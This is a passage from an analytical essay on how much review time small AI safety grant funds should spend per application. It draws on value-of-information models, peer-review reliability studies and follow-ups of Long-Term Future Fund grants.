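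That comparison depends on how likely each effort is to succeed. A day spent looking for a project ten times better than the bar will usually fail to find one, while a day spent checking references will produce some information about the applicant. The essay says many of its points come from reasoning rather than experience, and Zhang credited most of the lessons to advice from senior grantmakers and abstract thought. Neither measured how often an extra hour of review changed a decision.

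Habryka seemed to take a very different view. He expected the average grant to be net negative if a fund skipped the 5 to 10 extra hours he thought it needed to vet an unfamiliar applicant. It isn't clear whether he meant that such grants would do harm or only that they would do less good than the money could do elsewhere.

Suppose Habryka meant that strangers would do no good on average (m = 0). The fund should then refuse them by default, and review is valuable because it might find an exception. With σ = 0.5, exceptions are so rare that the five-hour check on a $25,000 grant is worth less than a cent, so the fund should skip it. With σ = 2, the check is worth about $8,100 and leads the fund to approve 29% of the applicants. On this reading, his advice makes sense only if strangers vary widely, with some excellent and others harmful.

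Habryka's claim is compatible with Zhang's argument. Zhang mainly warned against agonising over an application once the evaluator has a fair idea of it, while Habryka described how much work it takes to get that idea. An evaluator may be right to spend several hours on a stranger and almost none on a borderline applicant whose last two projects they have read. However, Habryka had no data on what happens when a fund skips the checks, and saying that the average value of unchecked grants is zero or below is a strong claim about people who mostly want to do a few months of research.

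Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) later described some of what checks had revealed. ("Longtermist" refers to work meant to improve the long-run future.) In one case, an academic proposed research on existential safety that the application called new. Nobody at the fund knew the area, so Zhang asked a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said such work was common there. In another case, a different grantmaker who had already rejected the applicant told Zhang about serious problems with the project leader's competence in a sensitive field.

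Both answers came from outside the application, from people who already knew the field or the applicant, so each may have taken only a short conversation. An evaluator could reread the proposal for hours without finding this kind of evidence.

Asking other funders is especially useful because of adverse selection, the tendency for a new funder to attract projects that better-informed funders have refused. Suppose an evaluator estimates a proposal at 1.5, then lowers the estimate to 1.1 after learning that several other funders have passed on it. The value of a five-hour check on a $25,000 grant then rises from $25 to $1,200, because there is now a real chance that someone else knows of a reason to refuse the proposal.

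In a comment on Zhang's cases, Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund said that consulting other grantmakers was worthwhile for large grants, such as those above $50,000, but could take too much of those grantmakers' time for smaller ones. Manifund had consulted others on 2 of its roughly 20 grants. Each request interrupted the people consulted and made the applicant wait for the slowest reply. Funders that worked in rounds could instead send one list of 40 names.

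The calculation should also include applicants' time. *What is the overhead of grantmaking* models a whole grant programme, including the time spent on unsuccessful applications. A one-hour interview with an evaluator also takes at least an hour of the applicant's time.

### When a small grant could do harm

The benefits of review discussed so far grow in proportion to the size of the grant, but the harm a grant can do does not. A few thousand dollars could pay someone to publish dangerous technical details, or to represent AI safety to officials so badly that they stop listening to anyone else in the field. The ARM Fund contrasts its grants with venture capital, where the investor's worst result is usually losing the whole investment.

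Suppose a project has a 2% chance of doing harm that the funder would pay $500,000 to avoid. The expected loss is $10,000, whether the grant is for $5,000 or $150,000. A check that catches half of such cases is worth up to $5,000, so it would justify nearly 60 hours of review at $85 an hour, or ten hours at $500 an hour.

The check is worth that much only if the funder would otherwise have made the grant. To make up for an expected loss of $10,000, a $25,000 grant has to do at least 1.4 times as much good per dollar as the bar, before counting the harm, and a $5,000 grant has to do at least three times as much. If it would do less, the funder can refuse it without a check. Even a clean result would leave about half the risk, so the $5,000 grant would still have to do twice as much good per dollar as the bar.

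False alarms reduce the check's value further. Suppose the check also leads the funder to refuse one in ten harmless projects, each a $25,000 grant with v = 1.5. The funder loses $12,500 per refusal, which averages about $1,200 per check and lowers the check's value from $5,000 to $3,800. If the funder refused four in ten, the check would be worth almost nothing.

In one of Zhang's cases, waiting for a full investigation would have delayed a sound project for no benefit. Zhang had mild concerns about an applicant's history and had begun to look into them when another grantmaker funded the applicant, apparently without doing the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

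Rejecting a harmful project also does less good if someone else pays for it. Many of the rejected projects in Zhang's examples later received money from other grantmakers or private donors. The first funder then saved its own money but did not prevent the harm, unless it warned the others.

A check for harm is most valuable when the possible harm is large compared with the grant, the evidence is easy to get, and a refusal would probably stop the project. A call to a former employer about faked data may meet all three conditions. A long debate about whether an ordinary research project might indirectly speed up AI progress is less likely to meet them, because the evaluator may learn nothing from it.

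### When a few grants do most of the good

The normal distribution leaves out the projects that many funders care about most. With m = 1 and σ = 0.5, a grant that does ten times as much good as the bar is 18 standard deviations from the mean, so it is practically impossible. One grantmaker quoted in Zhang's 2022 essay thought that the best tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. In heavy-tailed distributions, extreme results are much more common than in a normal distribution.

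Heavy-tailed outcomes can make review either much more valuable or nearly useless. Suppose a $25,000 application has a 99% chance of doing half as much good as a grant of the same size at the funding bar, and a 1% chance of doing 50 times as much. On average it falls just below the bar, so it looks marginal. A review that could identify the rare success would be worth about $12,000. But if successes look like failures until the work is under way, review is worth nothing, however many hours it takes.

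*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies how a company should divide a limited number of test users among many ideas. If extreme successes are rare enough, a few large tests work best. If the tails are very heavy, the company should test more ideas with fewer users each, because most of the gains come from a few huge successes that even a small test will detect. Larger tests mainly help detect small improvements.

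According to a working version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), the value of the first small amount of testing depends on whether the distribution of gains has a finite third moment, the average of the cubed gains. In very heavy-tailed distributions this average is infinite, and the first small amount of testing is very valuable, whereas under a bell curve it adds almost nothing. Azevedo and his coauthors examined about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and found tails far heavier than this threshold. They concluded that Bing's tests were larger than necessary, and that it could run 20% more of them by dropping its preliminary screening.

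*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) recommends running more experiments but warns that additional ideas may be worse on average than earlier ones. If a fund advertised for many more applicants, planning to review each one lightly, the additional applications might also be worse on average.

A bigger problem for grantmakers is that a proposal reveals less than a small product test. Bing measures the effect of a change on real users, so a huge success shows up at once, while an evaluator has only a plan and a person's history. Chen argued that the best projects don't necessarily look good at the start, and gave the example of his own, the prediction-market company Manifold. It looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied to ACX Grants, which funded it, and other funders turned it down. If that is typical, a light review will let funders consider more projects but won't reliably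 pick out the best.

Chen used two imaginary sets of 100 projects to show how the balance between successes and disasters affects the case for filtering. In the first set, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them gains 600. A filter that removed all four harmful projects would add 400, but if it had more than a 40% chance of rejecting the big success, the funder would do worse on average than by funding everything.

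In the second set, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each. Funding everything loses 1,000, so careful review is essential unless the funder stops making grants. Chen suspected that real projects were more like the first set, because he thought the best projects did much more good than the worst did harm. Jeff Kaufman had pointed out in the same discussion that a grantmaker's losses may have no limit, unlike a start-up investor's. Neither had measured the distribution, and a few extreme cases could decide who is right.

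Given this uncertainty, *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* advises that evaluators who are very short of time should sometimes back a promising project after only a little investigation, because a project they decline for lack of time might have been excellent. The exception is a project that could do serious damage. This advice relies on evaluators recognising dangerous projects quickly, which is easier for some kinds of harm than others.

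### How review affects applicants and later grants

The model also assumes the first read gives unbiased evidence, but applicants have a strong incentive to make themselves look good. If they learn that a fund never checks excellent-looking proposals, more of them will write proposals that look excellent. A funder might then need to check some applications even when it doesn't expect the check to change its decision.

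*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes a model by Ben-Porath and others in which a funder has one grant to give and each applicant knows how good their own project is. The funder can find out how good a project is only by paying for an in-depth review. When the applicants look alike at the start, the best method is to set a threshold and ask them all to rate their own projects. If nobody claims to be above the threshold, the funder picks a winner at random. Otherwise it reviews the applicant with the highest claim, who gets the grant if the claim is true.

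Applicants gain nothing by exaggerating under these rules, because a false claim above the threshold would lead to a review and a refusal. If reviews take more time, the funder should raise the threshold, review fewer people and use the lottery more often. It should also use the lottery more when applicants are similar in quality, since choosing the wrong one then matters less.

The funder in this model spends all its review time on the applicant who claims to be best, but Zhang advised spending little time on grants that are clearly good. The two are easier to reconcile if the evaluator asks why a grant looks clearly good. An applicant's published research is hard to fake, so the evaluator may not need to look further. But a claim to have led a successful project deserves at least a quick call to someone who was there.

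Carnehl and colleagues also model a funder whose first screen is quick but unreliable. In their model, the funder should tell applicants the result and let them appeal for a full review. Applicants who know the screen underrated them have a reason to appeal, while weak applicants don't, because a full review would reveal their weakness. The evaluator's hours then go to cases where the first decision was probably wrong.

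Better review can also discourage applications from people with little chance of success. Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, show that noisier evaluation makes success depend less on merit, so more weak candidates apply. They tested the prediction on the European Research Council, which in 2014 changed how it divided money among academic fields. A one-standard-deviation increase in the noise of a field's evaluations raised the number of applications by 0.4 standard deviations.

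Careful review deters weak applicants only if applying takes a lot of time. An astronomer who has to spend 116 hours on a proposal will think hard about the odds, but the Long-Term Future Fund's form took less than an hour. A weak applicant with a 2% chance of winning $25,000 could expect $500 for that hour. Even if better review cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected return would still be $125, more than many students earn in an hour. Deterrence is therefore a weak reason for small AI safety funds to review more carefully, unless they also make applying harder.

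It is less clear whether stricter review leads applicants to improve their projects. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Augias and Perez-Richet in which applicants can work to improve their proposals. When only exceptional proposals are worth funding, the funder does best by committing to a standard even higher than the one it cares about. It turns down some good proposals, but the others improve. But Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2019), in *Disincentive Effects of Evaluation*, present a model in which more informative evaluation tends to reduce the effort people put into designing good projects. They conclude that better evaluation can even leave a funder with fewer high-value projects.

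An evaluator can also improve a plan. Raising v by 0.1 on a $25,000 grant is worth $2,500, slightly more than the five-hour check on a grant at the bar, and it works just as well when the decision to fund is already certain. Zhang doubted that evaluators should do this routinely, because changing someone's plans properly takes several conversations, quick comments from a funder can push people in the wrong direction, and advice rarely turns a rejected project into an outstanding one. Zhang thought the best applicants might be an exception, since advice could add the most value to their projects.

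Finally, a funder can learn by making a grant. The ARM Fund says that its managers, then at the Long-Term Future Fund, first funded Robert Miles's videos when other funders were sceptical about using videos to explain AI safety to the public. The managers made the grant partly to find out whether this could work, and now count it among their better ones. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* likewise describes small seed grants that keep an unproven organisation running long enough for grantmakers to judge whether to invest more.

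A pilot can provide better evidence than a long review. Suppose a $100,000 project is exactly at the bar, with σ = 0.5. The five-hour check would be worth about $8,900. If the funder instead paid for the first $10,000 of work, and the results revealed v with an error of 0.5, that information would be worth about $12,700 for the decision on the other $90,000. On average, the pilot money would also do as much good as any other spending at the bar. But the funder would have to wait for the results and find time to judge them.

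## How much review improves the choice of grants

The value of the five-hour check in the examples above depended on an assumed level of reviewer accuracy. Small AI safety funds have published little that could be used to measure that accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from science funding, where researchers have compared different reviewers' opinions of the same proposal and examined what the winners went on to produce.

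### Agreement between reviewers

The usual measure of agreement is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. The rest comes from chance and from which reviewers read each proposal. Reliability ranges from 0, where scores carry no information about the proposals, to 1, where every reviewer gives a proposal the same score. It sets an upper limit on accuracy, but scores can fall short of that limit because reviewers can agree and all be wrong.

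Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. They collected scores and written critiques from 43 reviewers on 25 applications, and found no agreement among reviewers in either. Reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses also gave different scores. An application's result seemed to depend more on which reviewers read it than on the research it proposed.

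NIH panels discuss applications before settling on final scores. Carnes and Pier (2017) presented results from several panels that had separately reviewed the same applications. Discussion brought members of each panel closer to agreement but didn't bring the panels closer to one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

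A second opinion at a small fund can have the same weakness. At the LTFF, the principal investigator scored an application first, so a similar score from another manager would be weak evidence that either score was right.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the applicant and least about the significance of the research, where reaching 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Forscher and his coauthors suspected that reviewers judged applicants by counting publications and past grants, which would make their scores agree even if the scores were wrong.

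### Why selected proposals make reviewers look worse

These experiments used only proposals that had won funding, some only after revision, partly because the NIH doesn't release information about unsuccessful applications. They therefore mostly tested how well reviewers distinguish between good proposals. Reviewers who can easily tell a good proposal from a hopeless one may still disagree about which of two good ones is better.

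The effect follows from the definition of reliability. Let V be the variance in quality between proposals, E the variance of one reviewer's error, and n the number of reviewers whose scores the funder averages. Then

reliability = V / (V + E/n)

Removing the weak proposals shrinks V and leaves E about the same, so reliability falls even though the reviewers are no worse.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, measured how well reviewers agreed in pools that included the rejected applications. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, one reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61. For 72 applications to a biomedical programme, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. When they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds or fewer of either pool, the standard estimate of reliability fell to zero or almost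 zero.

Part of that collapse comes from the method, because they chose the best proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. A fairer but rough estimate assumes that quality and errors are normally distributed, that one reviewer has a reliability of 0.34 in the full pool, and that three earlier reviewers have picked out the top 18%, which is about where the 25 applications in Pier's experiment ranked. A new reviewer judging only those proposals would have a reliability of about 0.21. That is much lower than 0.34 but still above 0.14, the top of the 95% confidence interval for Pier's result. Selection therefore explains much of the poor agreement in the experiments, but perhaps not all of it.

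For a small fund, the full-pool figures are the better guide to a first read, which covers every application. Extra hours mostly go to applications that have passed the first read and differ less from one another, so the more discouraging figures better indicate what those hours can achieve.

### More reviewers and deeper reviews

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. The funders used about three to five reviewers per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

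These figures give an estimate of how much review improves a fund's choices. A fund that knew exactly how good each application was would choose better grants, on average, than one that picked at random. If quality is normally distributed and reviewers' errors are independent, a fund that picks the highest-scoring applications gets a share of that improvement equal to the square root of the reliability.

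| Reviewers per application | Already-selected NIH proposals (Forscher and colleagues) | Research Council of Norway (Hesselberg and colleagues) | Full NIH pool (Erosheva and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 48% | 58% |
| 2 | 38% | 61% | 71% |
| 3 | 45% | 69% | 78% |
| 5 | 54% | 77% | 85% |
| 10 | 67% | 87% | 92% |

In the full NIH pool, the first reviewer provides more than half of the possible gain, the second adds 13 percentage points, and the tenth adds less than one. Extra reviewers raise the percentage more among already-selected proposals, but those proposals are more alike, so the possible gain is smaller. All the percentages are upper limits, since they are calculated as if the average opinion of a very large panel were the truth.

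There is little evidence on whether more hours from each reviewer, as opposed to more reviewers, improve the choice of grants. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers who had to assess an application in depth gave scores only about 6% closer to the application's average than ordinary panel members did. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Correcting for each reviewer's habitual harshness or generosity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%.

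The funders had not assigned reviewers at random, and the study had no record of how many hours they spent. Disagreement between specialists is also not always a bad sign, since each may have spotted a real flaw that the other missed. Still, if deeper reading made reviewers much more accurate, it would probably have brought their scores closer together than it did.

One apparent exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research grants that found very high agreement among experts. It measured how far scores lie from their average, which also shows high agreement when reviewers give nearly every proposal a similar score. One of the Norwegian funders had the smallest deviations of the four but also the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together.

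### Whether scores predict results

Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. In 2015 they reported that applications with better review scores led to more publications and citations.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall replied in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) that many of those grants had scores too poor to win funding by then. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20% and found that scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations within that group. If the NIH had funded only the best-scoring half of these grants, it would have included 58% of those that ended up in the top half for citations, compared with 50% in a random draw. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

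Fang and his coauthors concluded that reviewers cannot reliably rank good applications, and suggested a lottery among the top fifth. But their figures could also be read somewhat more favorably to review. The line they fitted to the data falls by 9.6 citations for each percentile point, so it predicts about 96 more citations for a grant at the 5th percentile than for one at the 15th, while the median grant received about 128. Scores explain so little of the variation because citations differ greatly from grant to grant, but a funder that cares about the average result can still benefit from scores that are weak predictors.

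However, that slope may overstate how well reviewers can predict a grant's success. Grants scored at the 2nd percentile or better clearly did better than the rest, but the differences among the rest were not statistically reliable. Citations per paper also roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH was becoming more selective. Later grants would therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, even if reviewers could not predict success at all.

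None of these studies shows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* also follows only the 227 funded applications out of 2,063. If reviewers are best at rejecting hopeless proposals, their clearest successes are missing from the data. A systematic review by Cochrane, a medical research network, found "little empirical evidence" on the effects of grant review, according to *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a randomised trial from 2021.

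### What became of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants

In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere followed up on the grants the LTFF made in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He excluded five because of possible conflicts of interest. For the other 23, he searched online for what the grantees had produced and compared it with each grant's stated purpose.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
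| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, but more than a third of the money went to projects that Sempere couldn't judge. He had not seen the applications, and he contacted few people. When he followed up on some of the grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better, which supports the managers' reliance on track records.

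The ratings measure each project against its own aims. They don't show how much good each one did, and a single grant could have done nearly all the good in the set. Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles as more successful than expected because average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. He added that it mattered more whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he could not measure.

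A sample this small is also weak evidence of how good the managers were at finding rare successes. If one grant in 20 is a huge success, a set of 23 has a 31% chance of containing none. Sempere did not look at the applicants the fund had turned down, who made up about three-quarters of the total in the April round. Without them, and without a record of the hours spent on each application, his ratings are not enough to determine whether more vetting would have led to better choices.

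In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can assessed how the fund made decisions, with little attention to what its grants had achieved. It concluded that the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but answered slowly and needed to record more and better reasons for its grants. Giving What We Can blamed both problems mainly on the fund's difficulty expanding capacity as applications grew. It still recommended the fund, partly because it knew of no clearly better option for donors. Its researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation they assessed, including planning and correspondence.

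They also assessed a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Longview made fewer, larger grants than the LTFF and spent more time on each. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, found less room for improvement in Longview's process, but did not think this meant its grants did more good per dollar. Experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about even whether a grant is good or bad, and many projects are too new to have a track record. Giving What We Can, which had helped set up the Longview fund, decided to split its money equally between the two funds. Even a clear difference in results would have been hard to attribute to the extra time, because Longview mostly funded established organisations and the LTFF mostly funded individuals and new projects.

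### The video game grant

The best-known complaint about the LTFF's vetting concerns a $100,000 grant it approved in July 2022 for a video game. The game was meant to explain the stop button problem, which is that an AI pursuing a goal may have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. *Review of past grants*, a critique posted in 2024, pointed out that no game had appeared. It claimed there were many worse cases, including creators who had made barely any content and independent researchers who had published no papers, and called for a thorough evaluation of the fund's first seven years.

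Oliver Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He argued that most early-stage projects of this kind produce little, and that at market salaries $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good software engineer's time. He added that the fund made the grant when money was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find. Another manager believed the grantee had put in the promised hours. The fund could have paid in stages as the work progressed, but this manager warned that agreeing on the criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

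The managers also disagreed about whether a finished game would have been worth the money. Linchuan Zhang pointed to Universal Paperclips, a runaway-AI game that attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days, and knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. Habryka knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. If two experienced evaluators can't agree on the value of a popular game years after its release, scoring a whole portfolio of grants will be much harder.

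The critic chose the case because it had gone badly, so it doesn't show how often the fund made such mistakes. It also doesn't show that further checks would have changed the decision. A former employer might have described a habit of abandoning projects, or might have given a glowing reference. The low funding bar at the time may have mattered more than any gap in the vetting.

One manager said the fund had already commissioned some retrospective evaluations and been unhappy with the results. Such evaluations are easier to afford when grants are larger. *Looking Back to Give Better* describes how GiveWell, which mostly funds global health programmes, expanded its work in 2025 on comparing the projected and actual effects of selected grants. Zhang put GiveWell's average grant at more than $5 million, compared with about $40,000 at the LTFF. A $10,000 follow-up study would cost 0.2% of a $5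 million grant but 25% of a $40,000 one.

### A trial of short and long reviews

A fund could measure the effect of extra hours with a randomised trial. It would give a short review to every application that survives a first read. A random half would then get another five hours of review, including calls to people who know the applicant, before the fund decided which applications to support. Two or three years later, assessors who didn't know which applications had received the longer review would score what every applicant had done, whether or not the fund had paid for it. The difference between the two groups, after allowing for the value of any unspent money, would show what the extra hours had achieved.

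Such a trial would need a lot of applications, because the longer review would leave most decisions unchanged. Suppose it reversed one decision in five, and each reversal improved the outcome by half a standard deviation on average. The average improvement across all applications would then be a tenth of a standard deviation. The trial would need about 3,100 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting that. In the eleven months to March 2024, the LTFF received about 670 applications that were not clearly unsuitable. At that rate, the trial would take more than four years.

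It would be more efficient to give every application both reviews and, whenever they led to different decisions, toss a coin to choose which one the fund followed. On the same assumptions, about 630 applications would produce 126 disagreements, enough to detect the effect. The fund would also support some applicants whom one of the reviews had rejected, so the assessors could see what they did with the money. However, at five extra hours each, the longer reviews would take 3,150 hours, slightly more than the fund's total staff time for a year on Habryka's estimate.

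A responsible funder would not choose at random whether to fund an applicant it knew had faked data or planned something dangerous. It would have to refuse those applications and count them separately, so the trial would not measure one of the main benefits of careful vetting. Outstanding projects are also rare, so a single one could decide which group looked better. The assessors might disagree with one another as much as grant reviewers do, so each outcome would need several scores.

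If a fund recorded its decision before and after the extra hours of review, it could learn much sooner how often they change the decision. If 200 longer reviews reversed only four decisions, the fund would have spent 250 extra hours per reversal, or about $21,000 at $85 an hour. For grants of $25,000, that would almost certainly be a bad use of time unless one of the four reversals had prevented serious harm.

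## Whether evaluators' hours or money sets the limit

The $85 an hour in these calculations is roughly what an evaluator could earn elsewhere. That is the right figure for a fund that can buy as many hours as it wants at that rate, but small AI safety funds have rarely been able to. When the supply of hours is fixed, the right figure is the value of the best thing the evaluator could have done with the hour instead, which economists call the shadow price. An evaluator who spends an afternoon checking one applicant might otherwise have read another application, looked for someone to start a new organisation, or done their own research.

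### What an hour is worth

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote that he expected a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. If his team hired one person fewer, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. At $30 million over about 2,000 working hours, the new grantmaker would move $15,000 an hour. An hour of the grantmaker's time is worth much less than that, because without the hire the money would usually still be available a year later. If a dollar spent now does 10% more good than a dollar spent in a year, avoiding the delay is worth $3 million, or $1,500 an hour.

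At that price, a five-hour check costs $7,500. In the earlier model, the check was worth about 9 cents per dollar granted for a grant at the funding bar, so it breaks even on a grant of about $84,000. On a borderline $25,000 grant, it gains $2,230. Even a one-hour check gains $1,090 but costs $1,500, so the evaluator should decide after the first read unless the project could do harm. In that case, the $5,000 value of the check for harm described earlier still justifies about three hours.

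The 10% is a guess, and the price of an hour rises and falls with it. Some projects don't survive a delay. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Coefficient gave them seed money. Catherine Brewer, who works there, thought the grant would probably not have happened if her team had been slower, because both researchers had other offers. Delayed grants also have less time to help if AI transforms the world within a few years, as some funders expect. But a funder who waits can earn a return by investing the money, and may know more next year about which projects deserve it.

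Muehlhauser thought a new hire might plausibly move more than $100 million. In a comment on Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Austin Chen of Manifund put the figure lower, at about $10 million a year for the average AI safety grantmaker. The table shows the price of an hour at each figure, and for a researcher who earns $85 an hour and whose work does ten times as much good per dollar as a grant at the bar.

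| What the evaluator would otherwise do | Price of an hour | Cost of a five-hour check | Smallest grant at the bar that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $85 an hour | $85 | $425 | $4,800 |
| Move $10 million a year, avoiding a delay that costs 10% | $500 | $2,500 | $28,000 |
| Do research worth ten times its cost | $850 | $4,250 | $48,000 |
| Move $30 million a year, avoiding a delay that costs 10% | $1,500 | $7,500 | $84,000 |
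| Move $100 million a year, avoiding a delay that costs 10% | $5,000 | $25,000 | $280,000 |
| Move $30 million a year that would otherwise do no good at all | $15,000 | $75,000 | $840,000 |

The rows about moving money probably overstate how much an extra hour would move, because they use the average hour and evaluators tend to take the best and easiest grants first. On the other hand, Hazell guessed that about a third of his time at Coefficient went on things other than grants, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos, so the hours he did spend on grants moved more money than an average over the whole year would suggest.

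For managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the table row about research is often the best guide, since most of them had other jobs in the field. Asya Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that she was not convinced that people doing good work of their own should also take on grantmaking, and that her doubt had made her less persuasive when she tried to recruit them.

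### Finding projects and sorting them

Active grantmaking may be a better use of an evaluator's time than any check. According to *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, finding a $1 million project at ten times the bar gains $9 million, 18 times as much as a correct decision on a project near the bar. That figure holds if the evaluator caused the project to get money that would otherwise have gone to something at the bar. A footnote adds that the factor of ten must account for what the project's staff would otherwise have done. If there was an even chance that another funder would have funded the project anyway, the expected gain falls to $4.5 million.

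Whether an evaluator's hour is worth more spent checking grants or searching for new projects depends on the size of the grants being checked. For a $1 million grant exactly at the bar, the five-hour check is worth about $89,000, or nearly $18,000 an hour. A month spent searching for a $1 million project at ten times the bar would need about a one-in-three chance of success to match that hourly value. But for $25,000 grants, the check is worth only about $450 an hour, and a month's search would do better even with a 1% chance of success. If a small fund could give the project it found only $150,000, the search would need about a 5% chance of success to match checking $25,000 grants.

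Grants worth finding can also be small. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay argued that a grant of $5,000 or $10,000, to help someone write a paper or test a new idea, can be expected to do as much good as another $200,000 spent elsewhere. If that is right, a $10,000 grant of this kind gains the equivalent of $190,000, enough to pay for more than 120 hours of an evaluator's time even at $1,500 an hour. Stein-Perlman agreed that small opportunities can be great, but admitted to not being good at finding them. The high value of evaluators' time is therefore a reason to stop agonising over borderline small grants, but an outstanding small grant can still be worth that time.

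### How to tell what is scarce

A funder can run short of hours, of money, or of projects worth funding. Each shortage leaves different signs.

| What is scarce | What happens to the money | What happens to proposals | Funding bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' hours | Some sits idle | Promising ones wait, or get a refusal without a proper look | Steady |
| Money | It goes out soon after it arrives | Evaluators refuse some that they have examined and like | Rises |
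| Good projects | Some sits idle | Evaluators have time for all of them and like few | Steady or falls |

Unspent money alone doesn't show that a funder needs more evaluators. The funder may have found little worth funding, or it may be saving on purpose. Similarly, a rising bar for funding can come from better applications or from fewer donations.

A funder can also be short of both evaluators' time and money. This is the case if it could do more good with one more hour, and also with one more dollar. The choice between adding time and adding money then depends on what each costs.

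The answer also depends on the funder's standards. One commenter on *EA is vetting-constrained* pointed out that the vetting a funder needs ranges from none, if it has no standards, to more than it could ever do, if its standards are high enough. A funder that complains of too few evaluators could therefore hire more or accept more risk. The commenter suspected that most funders in effective altruism should accept more risk.

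### Volunteers and spare money in 2019

*EA is vetting-constrained* began with the puzzle that effective altruism had billions of dollars behind it, yet many talented people couldn't find work in it. The author, who posts as toonalfrink, estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations wanted to use that money to employ those people, and knew at least five of the founders. Either grantmakers had assessed these organisations and judged them not good enough to fund, or they had not had time to assess them.

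The author thought both explanations were partly true, but gave more evidence for the lack of time. Besides the start-up whose answer was repeatedly delayed, another reached the interview stage with a funder before being turned down. When the founders asked why, the funder said it lacked the expertise to judge such projects, so it relied more on the applicants' references. If many funders worked this way, good applicants without well-known referees would lose out however much money was available.

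A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied that the easy grants were already taken and the next ones needed more work of every kind, so vetting was not quite the problem. Some teams were inexperienced and needed advice, some had vague ideas that needed sharpening, and some projects still had to be found. This widens the claim more than it contradicts it, since all of that work takes an experienced person's time. Another commenter thought the scarcest time belonged to the few senior experts whom grantmakers consult, so hiring more grantmakers would help less than people expected. A third objected that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in, and rely heavily on their judgment of the founders.

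The clearest evidence against the essay came from the manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects that help effective altruism grow. The fund's first open round had just brought in fewer applications than the manager expected, and the manager had time to vet more. The fund accepted about a quarter of them, and about half were clearly not good enough. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and further investigation confirmed the manager's first impression. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications a round. It was short of projects, so more evaluators would not have helped.

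The LTFF's position was less clear. After applications closed in early 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two weeks. Money was not the limit, because the fund sought more projects to spend it on. But managers with no time to read applications are unlikely to have asked for more. Oliver Habryka's estimate that evaluating a stranger took 5 to 10 extra hours suggests that the fund may have been short of good applications from people its managers already knew well enough to judge quickly. More hours would have let it consider strangers with the same money.

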